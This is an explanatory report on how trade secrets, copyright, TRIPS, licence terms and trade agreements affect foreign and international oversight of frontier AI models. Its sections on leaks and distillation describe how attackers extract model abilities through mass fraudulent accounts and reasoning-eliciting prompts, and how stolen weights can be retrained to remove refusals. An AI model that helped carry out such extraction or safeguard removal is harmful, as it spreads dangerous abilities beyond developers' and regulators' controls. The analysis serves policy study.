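# How intellectual property and licensing shape international oversight of frontier AI models

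## What is owned in a frontier model and who can grant access to it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. The makers of the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the use of their models over the internet and keep the models themselves on computers they control. Public bodies that want to know whether these models are dangerous, for instance whether one could help an attacker break into a power company's network, need someone to grant them some kind of access. The question is whether national ownership of frontier models, and the licensing income it brings, helps or hinders other countries and international bodies trying to check whether the models are safe.

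In intellectual property law, a licence is an owner's permission to use what a right covers. It differs from a government authorisation, which is a state's permission to release, export or share a model.

### The parts of a model and the law that covers each

The core of a model is its weights, often many billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. During training, a program works through a vast quantity of text and other data and gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer also holds the training data, the training methods, the code that trains and runs the model, the architecture (the design that determines how the numbers connect), and the results of its own safety tests. Many models also write out reasoning text, a record of intermediate working, before they answer.

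Engineers tend to use the term "IP" more broadly than lawyers do. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a technical survey, counts weights, architectures, training recipes and even a model's "capability profiles" among the protected assets. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) that no single right covers an AI system under US law, so a developer has to protect each component separately. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a fixed term in return for publishing how the invention works. Copyright covers human expression, such as a written program, but not the idea or method behind it. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A contract binds only the people who agree to it.

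| Part | Patent | Copyright | Main protection in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unlikely, as bare numbers | Unlikely, but no court has settled it | Trade secret and contract |
| Code | Possible for an eligible method | Yes, for what people wrote | Copyright and trade secret |
| Architecture | Possible for a specific technical improvement | Not the design, only written descriptions of it | Trade secret, with some patents |
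| Training data | No | Thin, for an original selection | Trade secret and contract |
| Training methods | Possible for a specific technical improvement | No | Trade secret |
| Reasoning text | No | Unlikely without a human author | Secrecy while hidden, contract once shown |
| Safety test results | No | Written reports, not the facts in them | Trade secret and contract |

Reasoning text is an unusual case because it is output, which developers do not claim to own. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic assign to their users whatever rights exist in a model's answers. Major developers also forbid customers to use those answers to build a competing model, but this term binds only the customer. If the customer posts the text online, a stranger who trains on it has not breached the term. A developer that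 wants firmer control over its model's reasoning has to hide it from users.

Trade secret law protects some test results more clearly than others. John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering, argued in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (2025) that it can cover knowledge from testing about how to improve a system. A record of which safeguards failed and which repairs worked would easily qualify. The finding that a model can help with a cyberattack, on its own, qualifies less clearly. US law requires that the information have economic value because rivals don't know it, and it is unclear what a rival would gain from learning this.

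### Why secrecy carries most of the weight

Patents give little protection to the most valuable parts of a frontier model. Bare numerical values cannot be patented under US law, according to Sidley Austin's chapter in Chambers. US courts are also wary of machine learning claims in general. In *Recentive Analytics v Fox Corp*, the appeals court for patent cases held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible for a patent unless the applicant has improved the machine learning itself. The US patent office has since become more welcoming to machine learning claims. In France, a patent on an isolated model is unlikely, and an applicant has a better chance claiming a system or process in which the model produces a technical effect, according to Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026). In *Whose AI Is It Anyway?*, Chiruvolu, Kirk and colleagues (2026) see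 wider scope for patents on AI tools in Britain and the EU, and suggest that some companies may be moving away from secrecy as a result.

Even where a patent is available, a frontier developer may not want one, because the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. If a developer patents a training method, every competitor can learn the method from the patent. Trade secrecy needs no registration, has no expiry date, and protects things that patents and copyright may not, including numerical values and the knowledge of what did not work. However, it gives the developer no claim against a rival who discovers the same thing independently or by reverse engineering. Chambers describes a common compromise in which developers patent selected improvements and keep weights, data and know-how confidential.

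Developers do not understand in detail how a frontier model's weights produce its behaviour. Villasenor thinks the weights can still be a trade secret, because the US definition of a trade secret depends on what outsiders know and does not require the owner to understand the information. To sue, though, the owner would have to describe what the defendant took. Developers that publish their weights give up secrecy in them but, as Villasenor observes, usually keep the data, source code and methods secret.

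The economist Birgitte Andersen regards the drift towards secrecy as a change in who holds power. In Big Innovation Centre's *When AI Innovation Moves Beyond Intellectual Property*, she argues that the old exchange of protection for disclosure is eroding, and that intellectual property becomes "irrelevant" if development leaves the system. This overstates the law, since the main treaty on intellectual property counts undisclosed information as intellectual property. But her point about disclosure is sound and matters for oversight, because a foreign regulator can read a published patent without asking anyone but can learn a trade secret only from the company that holds it.

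### Whether copyright covers weights

If copyright protected model weights, their owner could sue someone who obtained a leaked copy, even if that person had never agreed to any terms. Copyright would also give developers a legal basis besides contract for enforcing the conditions they attach to published weights.

Henderson and Lemley think that model weights probably have no copyright protection under US law, mainly because they lack a human author. The US Copyright Office requires that a human exercise creative control over a work and form its expressive elements, and it has compared a prompt to a patron's instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where engineers choose the data and the procedure but an automated process sets the billions of individual values. They add that weights are functional, since they are instructions for turning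 inputs into outputs, and US copyright excludes methods of operation.

A decent argument for copyright in weights is that they resemble a compiled computer program. Copying a compiled program infringes copyright even though hardly anyone can read its ones and zeros, and people who take weights likewise copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights, unlike a compiled program, don't derive from code that a person wrote. A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of the training data it selected. But developers mostly scrape that data from other people and filter it automatically, which leaves little creative selection to protect. The claim would also be awkward in court because it would support authors suing AI companies, who argue that models contain their works.

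That last idea has some technical support. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats weights as a compressed version of the training set and calls it an open question whether a model's trainers are its authors. If a court accepted the compression theory, some of the copyright in a model might belong to the novelists and newspapers whose work it was trained on.

The EU's database right might also protect model weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* first sets out the obstacles to copyright, chiefly an EU rule that expression dictated by technical function is not original, and then turns to the database right. That right lasts fifteen years and is granted for substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents, but the EU's Court of Justice does not count money spent on creating the contents. The post replies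 that training organises information already present in the data. This seems strained, because developers spend their money producing numbers that nobody had before. The right is also limited to companies and individuals based in the EU, so it would not help a developer in California.

The case against copyright in model weights is stronger than the case for it, but courts could still disagree. According to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established such copyright as of mid-2026. A cautious owner therefore plans as if it had none and relies on secrecy, contracts and physical control of its computers.

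### What the international rules require

Patents, copyrights and trade secrets exist under national laws, which differ. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), known as TRIPS, sets a minimum level of protection that every member must provide. It also requires each member to treat other members' nationals no worse than its own. Governments concluded the agreement in 1994 and amended it in 2017. Its preamble describes intellectual property rights as "private rights".

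Article 31 concerns patents. Under it a government may use a patented invention, or let somebody else use it, without the owner's consent. People usually call this a compulsory licence. The conditions are fairly strict:

- The government must judge each case on its merits, and the would-be user must first have sought a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A member may waive that attempt in an emergency or for public non-commercial use.
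- The permission is non-exclusive, goes no further than its purpose requires, and must mainly supply the domestic market. Article 31bis relaxes the domestic condition, but only for pharmaceuticals.
- The owner must receive adequate payment, and a court or other independent authority must be able to review both the decision and the sum.

Little of what an outsider would want from a frontier model comes under Article 31, because developers seldom patent it.

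Article 39, the provision that matters for weights, covers "undisclosed information" that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder must be able to stop others from acquiring, disclosing or using the information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples of such practices. Kilic (2024) recounts in *Into Uncharted Waters* that American negotiators wanted the treaty to recognise trade secrets as property, but the drafters put the subject under the law of unfair competition and avoided the word "owner".

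This leaves governments some room, though how much is disputed. A regulator that obtains weights under a statute to test them is not obviously engaged in dishonest commerce. ‘t Hoen (2025), in *Non-disclosed information and trade secrets*, goes further and argues that Article 39 does not prevent compulsory licensing of know-how, the unpublished practical knowledge needed to make a product work. She acknowledges that this point became contentious in the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement negotiations. Her textual case is good, since Article 39 does not ban compulsory licensing. However, the article also sets no procedure or payment rule for such licensing, so a government that forced a developer to share its secrets would lack the template that Article 31 provides for patents.

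A separate paragraph of Article 39 protects test data that companies must submit to win approval for new medicines and farm chemicals. It does not cover AI safety results, so a developer that gives these to a foreign regulator is protected only by the general rule on undisclosed information and whatever confidentiality that country's own law provides. *Harmonising Trade Secret Protection in AI* (Fontanela, Costa and Marocco, 2026) describes Article 39 as a global minimum for the protection of code, weights and training pipelines, to which some later trade agreements add clauses on source code.

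### Three meanings of national ownership

People who say that a country owns a frontier model usually mean that a private company holds it under that country's law. OpenAI's models are American in this sense, but the US government does not own them, and the company decides who may see the weights. The strength of a company's position depends on its home state, the country whose law governs it. Kilic notes that the US Supreme Court recognised trade secrets in 1984 as property that the constitution can protect, so a government that improperly reveals one may owe compensation, whereas EU law does not treat them as an exclusive right.

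A government can restrict access to a model without owning any shares in the company that developed it. It can use export rules to forbid the company to send weights abroad or to let foreigners use the model, as the United States did in 2026. These rules can block access that the company is willing to give, but they do not by themselves oblige it to open the model to a foreign inspector.

A state may also own part of the business. If it held a tenth of a developer's ordinary shares, it would receive a tenth of any dividend and cast a tenth of the votes. A revenue-sharing agreement would bring it money without votes. Neither arrangement would give it the model's weights, but it would have a financial interest in the sales of a company it may also have to regulate.

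A developer, its government and its shareholders can have different powers over access to a model. A British institute that wants to test an American model before release needs the developer's consent, and also authorisation from the US government if it requires this for foreign testing. A third government with a minority shareholding in the developer could lobby the board but could not grant access on its own.

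### Inspecting, using and copying

One form of access is inspection access, which means being allowed to examine a model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has empowered the European Commission to demand this access, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The relevant provisions are Article 91 for documents and information, Article 92 for evaluations and access to the model, and Article 93 for orders to correct a fault (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The rules apply to foreign providers that supply the European market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

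Use access means running a model for one's own purposes, as a firm does when it pays to have a model draft its contracts. The firm sends and receives text, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. An overseer with use access can learn a good deal, but only what any customer could, and must follow the developer's terms of use. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms can discourage good-faith research.

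Copying access means obtaining what one needs to reproduce the model. The clearest example is theft of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, notes that a competitor with a stolen model could reuse it, adapt it or sell its services at negligible marginal cost. A state that received the weights lawfully and had enough computers to run them would have the same technical ability.

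Someone allowed to use or inspect a model may be able to copy it, at least in part. Heavy use can produce a partial copy through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract the reasoning, coding and other abilities of its Claude models. An inspector could also copy a model by taking away its weights. The risk is much smaller if the inspector only sends questions to a model on the developer's own premises, so an owner may object to handing over a copy without objecting to inspection.

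### The overseers and the four views

The bodies that check frontier models differ mainly in whether they can require developers to provide access. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities by agreement with the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, also works with developers voluntarily. It appears to be the body that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) refers to by a newer abbreviation, in a report on a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI built with it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that the White House had settled the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests for leading American models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, exercises the compulsory powers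 of the AI Act, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An international network that governments launched in 2024 links these kinds of institutes so that they can compare testing methods, but it has no power of its own to demand a model.

Views on how ownership affects oversight fall roughly into four groups. Some hold that national ownership and secrecy make oversight possible, because a company that is sure of keeping its model can risk showing it to an inspector, and a home state can hold that company to account. Critics reply that trade secrets and national claims keep overseers out and leave them to judge a model on whatever its owner chooses to reveal. Others accept private ownership but want governments to be able to override it when safety requires, as they can with patents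 on medicines. The most ambitious proposal is that states should own frontier models jointly, which would give the countries bearing the risk both a right to inspect the models and a share of the income.

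## The view that national ownership and secrecy make oversight possible

Much of the case that ownership and secrecy help oversight comes from American hearings about espionage. The House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025) records a May 2025 hearing at which a subcommittee questioned five witnesses. They included Villasenor and Helen Toner, who now leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Toner testified on the subject again before a Senate committee in April 2026 (Toner, 2026).

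Villasenor and Toner value secrecy for different reasons. Villasenor wants to protect American competitiveness, does not believe that AI is an existential threat, and opposes most new AI regulation. Toner wants the government to watch frontier developers closely and thinks it must also help them keep their secrets. Together they supply most of the argument that secrecy makes oversight possible, though neither sets it out in full. Roughly, the argument is that leaks spread dangerous abilities to people no regulator can reach, while a government can regulate abilities that stay with a few known companies under one legal system. On this view, the companies can also attach safety conditions to every licence and cut off customers who break them.

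### What a leak would spread

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights escapes both controls and can retrain the model to remove its trained refusals. Toner considers weights the secret that most needs protection, because the thief gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build it. The weights probably take up several terabytes, so smuggling them out is difficult but possible.

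Methods leak more easily, because a valuable finding about how to train a model may fit into a single sentence, and researchers take such findings with them when they change employers. A rival that learns one saves time but still needs chips, data and staff to build a model.

Toner gives several examples of losses. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large amounts of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. These incidents show that the companies are vulnerable, though none was a theft of frontier weights, which would be the worst case.

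Villasenor extends the worry to regulators. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have made some developers report how they protected their weights and where their large computing clusters were. He told the House hearing that such a database would become "a target list" for foreign hackers, and in his written statement he cited the 2015 breach of US government computers that exposed data on 21.5 million people. This is a good reason not to collect descriptions of companies' defences in one place, but a weaker reason to withhold safety results, since a regulator can learn whether a model helps with bioweapons without knowing where its weights are stored. Toner adds that the companies already hold all this information and spies can already try to steal it from them, so what matters is how much risk another copy adds.

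### How distillation works and who has used it

A model's abilities can also leak through distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. They trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to every possible answer. If the teacher gave a photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog and a 9% chance of showing a wolf, the student learned from both numbers that dogs look like wolves.

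Customers of a hosted language model usually see only its text, so distillers now use the teacher to produce training data. They write thousands of prompts that exercise one skill, such as debugging code, save the answers, and train the student to give similar ones. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, and train the student to earn higher grades. Developers routinely distill their own models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaches the terms of service.

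Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese developers have done this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported it. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces the step-by-step text that developers use to train reasoning models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

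Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She told the senators that it supplies only part of a training process and that public information doesn't show how much it contributes. She also gives weight to other routes of theft and to innovation by Chinese engineers. At the 2025 hearing, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had called DeepSeek's progress "straight-up stealing". Toner disagreed there, saying that distillation seemed to be one small part of DeepSeek's work and that the company had trained its model on chips it bought in 2023, before American export rules covered them.

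US security agencies have since moved closer to Jensen's view. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three, and described distillation as the "core" of their development strategy. The agencies may know things that Toner did not, since she relied on public information and asked for more intelligence work on this question. But they infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and a company can send millions of prompts and still get most of its model's ability from other sources. Comparing models trained with and without the distilled data would provide much better evidence. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of 2025, although OpenAI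 did not release it until August of that year.

China rejects the charge. A spokesman for its embassy called earlier congressional findings about DeepSeek "groundless", according to The Washington Times (2025). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

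The most important question for oversight is whether a distilled model is more dangerous than the original. Anthropic argues that it is, because the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a model trained on Claude's answers to coding problems would see few of the requests that Claude refuses. But Anthropic's post gives no test results to support the claim. A copy made in China would also still face some regulation. Toner told the House hearing that China imposes "pretty hefty regulations" on its own AI industry.

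Distillation is also a problem for defenders of secrecy because it doesn't require access to a model's weights. Claude's weights never left the computers Anthropic uses, but some of its abilities spread because Anthropic sold access to it. To prevent this, a developer has to be stricter with its customers, and turning away inspectors would do very little.

### A few known owners

If a few companies in one country hold the strongest models, that country's government knows whom to ask for test results and whom to prosecute. Once thousands of people have copies of the weights, no government can recall them.

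Darrell Issa, who chaired the House hearing, pointed to chips as another source of government influence over AI companies. Export controls keep the most powerful chips from America's rivals, and nearly every leading American developer depends on them. Access to these chips, he said, "creates a bargain in which you really must work with the government". He meant that companies should guard their secrets in return for the chips, but a government could also require safety tests in return. Toner thinks the US government could also use existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to require companies to share information through secure channels.

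Companies have their own reasons to cooperate with their home state. Toner explained in 2025 that government testers have classified knowledge, for instance about weapons, that helps a developer run tests it already wants to run. When asked whether this collaboration should be compulsory, she answered "most likely not".

National ownership may make regulation feasible, but governments still have to regulate, and so far the arrangement has produced identifiable owners without much oversight. In April 2026 Toner told the Senate committee that private companies were building these systems "with little visibility available to Congress or the executive branch" and shared test results when and how they liked.

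Witnesses at the hearings explained why secrecy might help a home state oversee its own companies, but said little about why it would help other countries. Villasenor warned the House that policymakers abroad "will have little incentive" to protect the competitive advantage of American companies, and in his written statement he left the question of how to deal with them for "another day". Toner's proposals concern disclosure to the public, to the US government and to independent auditors. A regulator in Nairobi or London would benefit if Washington checked American models well, but would have to take the results largely on trust.

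### Licence conditions on hosted models

Owners can also impose safety rules by contract. A usage policy is the part of a hosted model's terms that lists what customers may not do with the model, such as planning a cyberattack. It can forbid things that are legal, and it applies to customers in every country without a treaty. Owners can refuse to serve some customers entirely. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

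Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, advise anyone who licenses AI to ask how they would detect a violation, what harm it could do and how they could enforce the terms. Hosting the model makes violations easier to detect and the terms easier to enforce, because the owner can monitor traffic and cut off an offender without going to court.

In practice this works unevenly. Chinese developers reached Claude through proxy services that resell access, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Each prompt could look harmless by itself, so Anthropic had to look for huge numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts.

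Stricter enforcement also has drawbacks. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would wrongly flag legitimate customers. The agencies recommend, among other measures, that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A safety researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts from an ordinary account can look much like a distiller, and might then publish findings based on answers the developer had altered. To avoid this, overseers would need accounts that the developer recognises and exempts.

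### Licence conditions on published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can attach a behavioural-use licence, which lets people use and adapt the model but forbids certain uses. Contractor and colleagues show how to derive such terms from a model's known weaknesses. For an image-recognition model that performs badly in poor light, they draft a clause banning its use in law enforcement, security and surveillance. Anyone who sublicenses the model must also display its limitations prominently.

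These licences are much harder to enforce. Each licensee runs the model on its own machines, so the owner cannot see the traffic or switch the model off. The licence can require annual audits or reports, but these help only with licensees the owner knows about. Otherwise the owner has to sue, either for breach of contract or for infringement of an intellectual property right. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the infringement claim may fail, and the contract doesn't bind a stranger who got the file from someone else.

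Vague wording is another problem. The licence for JSON, a widely used data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues observe that most users can persuade themselves they comply. They also expect some developers to avoid restrictive terms, because permissive licences tend to attract more contributors.

Even so, a licence can have some effect even if nobody sues. Large organisations have lawyers who check software terms before anyone uses the product, and Contractor and colleagues expect these organisations to obey restrictions to avoid expensive litigation. That may keep a cautious company from putting a weak model into a security camera, but it will not stop a criminal who is already risking prison. The defenders of secrecy are largely right that an owner can withdraw access only while it keeps the weights private, whatever publication may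 do for public scrutiny.

### When the home state rejects the conditions

In 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, rejected Anthropic's conditions of use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and the company refused two days later. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

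Anthropic went to court in California and Washington, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's position, not a response to a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. The judge barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

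On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the California case concerned a parallel designation under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

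According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority of the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Defenders of ownership rely on the same ability to enforce licence conditions. An owner can restrain a dangerous customer by changing or withdrawing its model, but a government that depends on the model has reason to fear that power.

Anthropic kept its conditions, and the Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms. But the conditions did not prevent the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purposes, and keeping them was expensive. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

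A defender could reply that only a private owner could have refused, since a ministry that held the weights would not have needed anyone's permission. This is a fair argument for private ownership, but it does not show that foreigners can rely on an owner's terms, since the surveillance ban protected only Americans. A home state can also stop uses that an owner would permit, as the export directive of June 2026 did.

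### What overseers need and what must stay secret

The defenders' main reply to their critics is that oversight and secrecy mostly concern different information. Toner's written statement for the 2025 hearing, published by CSET, her research centre, describes protecting developers' secrets and monitoring their technology as two national security interests that need not conflict. The most sensitive secrets, in her view, are the weights, architectures, training recipes, full datasets and chip designs. She would have companies disclose other things:

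- the results of tests for dangerous abilities
- the goals and rules that developers train their models to follow
- a company's reasons for thinking its safeguards are sufficient, often called a safety case
- how far the company uses AI to automate its own research
- warnings from employees, who would need legal protection

Toner would let the sensitivity of the information determine who sees it. Companies could publish some of it and send test results on cyberattacks or bioweapons to the government through secure channels. An independent auditor could examine the most sensitive material inside the company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement.

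Villasenor accepts part of this. He said at the hearing that disclosure rules could generally avoid touching trade secrets, though it would depend on the sector. He also thinks companies should not use trade secrets to escape liability, since courts can already let outside experts examine source code under a protective order. Issa was less trusting and called such an order "just a promise".

Toner's distinction is convincing for test results and the rules a model follows, which OpenAI and Anthropic already publish in some form. It is less convincing for the automation of research, because a rival would like to know which uses of AI speed up a competitor's work. A detailed safety case could also help an attacker by describing the safeguards. Auditors can handle both kinds of material without publishing it, but a non-disclosure agreement that the company helps to write determines whether a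 foreign government may see their findings.

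## The view that trade secrets and national claims keep overseers out

Critics of secrecy doubt that companies will separate safety information from commercial secrets as neatly as Toner proposes. The company first decides what counts as a secret, and it usually gains by claiming more. Kilic argues that companies can now easily claim a trade secret, while disputing the claim is slow and expensive.

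Almost anything inside an AI company could qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, lists research ideas and business strategies among the examples. He thinks even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret, if rivals would gain from knowing it. This is a problem for overseers, who mainly want to know what a model can do.

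### Secrecy claims in other industries

Kilic's evidence comes mostly from American disputes outside frontier AI. After Texas required companies to report their fracking chemicals, the companies claimed secrecy 10,120 times in reports on 12,140 operations between April 2011 and December 2012. In some places a company could make the claim by ticking a box. State regulators might know which chemicals a company had used, but secrecy rules limited what they could tell researchers and the public. A foreign AI overseer could face the same problem as those researchers if the developer's home government has the information but cannot share it.

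In Idaho, a trade secret claim concealed an unreliable budget formula. In 2011 the state began using the formula to set budgets for the home care of people with disabilities, and many of them lost 20 to 30% of their hours. Officials refused to explain the calculation, saying it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and a federal court made the state hand it over. It was a set of spreadsheet formulas that the state had written itself and never validated. The court found the results so unreliable that the state was cutting people's care arbitrarily, and ordered an overhaul. The challenge took three experts and more than $40,000, and the lawyers then spent another 2,000 hours reaching a settlement.

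The Idaho case supports Kilic's point that secrecy can protect bad work as well as valuable work. The case is weaker evidence about frontier models, because anyone who pays for an account can test a hosted model to some extent, whereas nobody outside the Idaho government could run the formula.

### Redactions in published safety protocols

Several American states have tried to make frontier developers publish their safety protocols, in which they explain how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires one from every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, along with a summary of test results when the company releases a new model. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according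 to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

Under the California statute, a developer may make redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same test, and neither version includes the public's interest in reading the redacted text as a factor. Both statutes also allow redactions to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the full text for five years.

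Suppose a company publishes a protocol for biological weapons risks and blacks out its testing method as a trade secret. A reader would learn that the company tested its model and judged the risk acceptable, but could not check:

- whether the testers switched off the model's trained refusals, which can hide an ability
- how many attempts the model had, and with what tools
- how close the result came to the company's danger threshold
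- whether anyone had seriously tried to break the safeguards

Hattingh gives an example of a lawful redaction. A developer invents an efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce from its basic premise alone, so the developer removes the whole procedure from the published version. He also expects companies to redact passages that a court would not recognize as trade secrets.

In September 2025, Hattingh objected mainly that draft bills let companies lawfully withhold safety-critical information, and also that the bills had no process for verifying or contesting a redaction. The redaction clauses that California and New York enacted fix neither problem. An attorney general could presumably argue that a redaction was not "necessary" and seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. But the official would first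 need some reason to suspect the removed passage.

American officials receive some information that the public does not. Large developers must regularly send each state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's new office may pass these summaries and its incident reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that the Act's definitions do not limit to American ones. A foreign overseer could therefore ask for them, but the office may refuse, and it may consider trade secrets when deciding.

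Hattingh also worries that generous exemptions will become hard to withdraw, because the US constitution protects trade secrets as property. *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* established this in 1984, when the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to publish data about Monsanto's pesticides. The court protected the data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not the data it submitted later, when the law no longer promised secrecy. Protection depended on whether the company had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it invested.

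In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their additives. It did so partly because American law had traditionally let the companies keep their ingredients secret, which gave them an expectation of secrecy even without a promise from the government. Hattingh fears that AI developers could make the same argument after a few years of redacting whatever they choose. Such rulings do not bind a foreign regulator, but they could limit what American authorities can later publish for foreign readers.

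Hattingh proposes two changes. Companies could no longer redact a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could review redactions and order a fuller version after hearing the company. The review would add little burden for developers, who already have to keep the originals, and federal rules on hazardous chemicals provide a precedent. Hattingh considers the public-interest exception the more important change, but it might achieve less than he hopes because he would still allow redactions for public safety. A company that lost the trade secret argument could often say that publishing a detailed test for bioweapons knowledge would help people who want to build such weapons.

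### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Many recent trade agreements forbid governments to demand source code, the text of a program as people write it, from foreign companies as a condition of selling their software. The clauses respond to a real fear that a government will make a company hand over its code and then pass it to a local competitor. Kilic dates the trend to the Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2015 and objects that the clauses go beyond TRIPS with only minimal exceptions. In her view, technology keeps overtaking the exceptions even as negotiators update them. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew what effective auditing of complex AI would require, so governments should avoid fixing limits on auditing in treaties.

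The wording differs considerably between agreements:

| Agreement | Whom the ban binds | What governments may not demand | What regulators may still demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Mexico–Canada (2018) | All three countries | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Both, for a specific investigation or similar proceeding |
| US–Malaysia (2025) | Malaysia only | Technology, production processes, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" | Source code and algorithms expressed in it, for a specific investigation or similar proceeding |
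| EU–Singapore (published January 2026) | Both sides | Source code | Source code, before or after sale, to enforce laws with a legitimate public purpose |
| EU–India (draft published February 2026) | Both sides | Source code | Source code, including as a condition of sale, to enforce laws with a legitimate public purpose |

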